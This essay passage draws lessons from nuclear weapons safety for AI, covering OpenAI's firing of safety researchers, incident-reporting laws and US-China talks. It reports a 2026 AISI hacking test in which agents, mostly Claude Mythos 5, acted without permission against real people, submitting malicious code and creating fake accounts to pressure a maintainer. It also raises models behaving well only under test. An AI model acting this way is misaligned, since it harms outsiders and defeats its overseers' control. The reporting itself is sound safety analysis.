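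In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

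Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who leak secrets, and a nuclear laboratory would have dismissed an engineer who mishandled classified papers. But the effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. Scott Sagan found that people in nuclear commands stopped reporting problems when they expected blame. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged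 open disagreement.

The Sandia engineers who campaigned against unsafe warheads met long delays and some hostility, yet Robert Peurifoy was still working at the laboratory when he briefed Senator Glenn fifteen years into his campaign. The engineers could also argue that a bomb failed the government's own standard, because the government had set a numerical limit on the risk of accidental detonation. Safety researchers at AI companies have no agreed limit to cite when they try to persuade managers that a risk is too high.

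### A test that reached real people

The best-documented near-miss of 2026 happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave AI agents a standard hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

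AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found that in ten of them an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

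In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The code was not merged, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It admitted that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. According to Anthropic, such access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

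In July 2026, a simulated attack in an AISI test reached the live internet. The incident closely resembles one at NORAD in November 1979, when simulated missiles entered a live warning system. Both organisations had run tests on equipment connected to live systems. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate centre, and AISI rebuilt its test environment.

AISI also investigated why the agent had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and read the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar but less marked results.

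The finding is a reason not to dismiss the incident as a misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. The American list of nuclear accidents tends to play down evidence of faults, as in its reassuring entry for the crash near Yuba City.

The project's refusal of the code is somewhat reassuring, because reviewing a stranger's code is an ordinary precaution against bad contributions. But the outcome also seems partly lucky, since AISI had not arranged that review and could not rely on every target having one.

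AISI made the incident public on 4 August, a week after it noticed the data leaving, and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) on 23 October. The detailed papers on Goldsboro came out half a century after the accident. But AISI had less to lose than a company selling the model, so its candour is weak evidence of how developers behave without outside scrutiny.

### Who has to report an incident?

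Laws now require some AI companies to report serious incidents to a government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set deadlines of a few hours, but they cover damage to networks and data in general and were not written specifically for AI systems that exceed their instructions.

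The public has learned little from these laws so far. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Most public knowledge of the 2026 incidents comes from accounts that companies, evaluators and AISI chose to publish. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed an escape from a hacking test before AISI did.

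The definition of a reportable incident may matter as much as the reporting deadline. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AISI incident would probably have fallen outside it, because Mythos 5 hurt nobody and tried to deceive a stranger rather than its developer. The US Defense Department's definition of an accident similarly left out the four hydrogen bombs that crews found with their arming switches closed in 1962.

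Amodei has proposed a broader duty for companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to publish serious incidents that they attribute to the model. He also wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. These evaluators would resemble the "red teams" that the Drell panel wanted for warheads. The panel's reviewers would also have been able to take a dispute to two cabinet secretaries. An evaluator whom a company invites in needs some equivalent, because the company can ignore the evaluator's advice or end the invitation.

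### Will disclosure be as uneven as in the Cold War?

The AI incidents that outsiders know best all involved models from American companies. The short list of Chinese incidents, like the short list of Soviet nuclear accidents, is not proof of greater care. Chinese companies may test fewer agents with internet access, publish less, or both.

American engineers could not take apart a Soviet warhead during the Cold War, but anyone with enough computing power can test an AI model if its developer publishes the weights, as several Chinese companies do. Such tests can reveal faults in the model, but not what happened inside the company that built it or how the company's unpublished models behave.

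In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording, which differs slightly. The White House refers to "SI" (super intelligence), President Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the agreement but gives no detail on what either side must report.

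A channel between the American and Chinese governments could be valuable even if neither ever volunteers an embarrassing fact. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into servers in China, the victims could not quickly tell whether anyone had ordered the attack, as with an unauthorised missile launch. A quick call might help, but a working line does not guarantee a useful answer. When Leonid Brezhnev complained about the NORAD alarm, the Carter administration rejected his complaint.

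### Where the comparison breaks down

A government can leave nuclear weapons in a bunker for decades and still get most of what it wants from them, because they deter simply by existing. AI companies earn money when people use their models, so they would lose their business if they adopted the Soviet method of reducing accidents by reducing exposure. Government ownership did not guarantee the safety of nuclear weapons, but a president could take every bomber off alert with one order, and nobody has comparable authority over an industry.

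Two governments had almost all the warheads, whereas several companies in at least two countries can build advanced AI, and the race model suggests that five rivals are harder to restrain than two. Agreements on AI would also be harder to check, since each government could count the other's silos from space, but a training run looks much like other work in a data centre.

AI models, unlike bombs, can be copied. Someone who found a bomb the Air Force had lost would have one bomb, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and the owner cannot get them back. Copies also share their faults, so a thousand of them may fail in the same way at once, an extreme case of common-cause failure. However, a company can correct a model on its own servers in a day, whereas the United States took more than fifteen years to fit modern safety devices to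 some of its bombs.

The most important difference between AI agents and nuclear weapons is that agents can act toward a goal. A fire is extremely unlikely to produce, by chance, the signal that opens a warhead's strong link, but an agent can try one route after another until something works, as Mythos 5 did when it backed up its malicious code with fake accounts. Engineers therefore cannot treat an agent's failures as random, and multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards to estimate the overall risk would be even more misleading than it was for bombs.

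Walske's limits gave "never" an agreed meaning for American warheads. AI developers have no comparable event to rule out and no accepted limit on its probability. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models but expects their judgements to be contested, given the current state of risk assessment.

Tests can show that an AI agent has a low failure rate only if they resemble real use. An evaluator could run the agent millions of times, whereas no military could have observed enough accidents to show that its bombs met Walske's limit. But if the model can tell a test from the real world, it could behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

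### Lessons that survive

Some of the lessons are about how organisations behave, so they also apply to private companies and software. The best supported is to keep tests separate from live systems, which NORAD and AISI each learned from almost the same mistake. AI agents make this separation more important because they may look for connections that the testers forgot.

The nuclear record also gives good reason to set limits before a product depends on exceeding them. The Navy might have accepted a safer explosive if using one had been a condition of designing the Trident II. Once the missile existed, switching explosives meant rebuilding it. The equivalent for an AI company is to decide before training starts what evidence of safety a model will need, and to make the model's advocates supply it. The Drell panel asked for the same burden of proof, which does not require an exact probability.

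Outside reviewers need access to accident reports as well as to the product, because accident reports prompted Peurifoy's campaign. The most informative nuclear accidents were often ones in which nothing exploded, so a reporting law that covers only deaths and catastrophes would leave the equivalent AI reports closed to reviewers.

Some lessons from nuclear weapons apply poorly to AI. Separate storage worked because bombs were few, heavy and inert. Launch procedures that waited for explosions worked because an attack had an unmistakable sign, but a model that is slowly getting out of control may show none. Neither superpower had an accidental nuclear explosion, but that record provides almost no evidence about AI because engineers achieved it with objects that did not move on their own.
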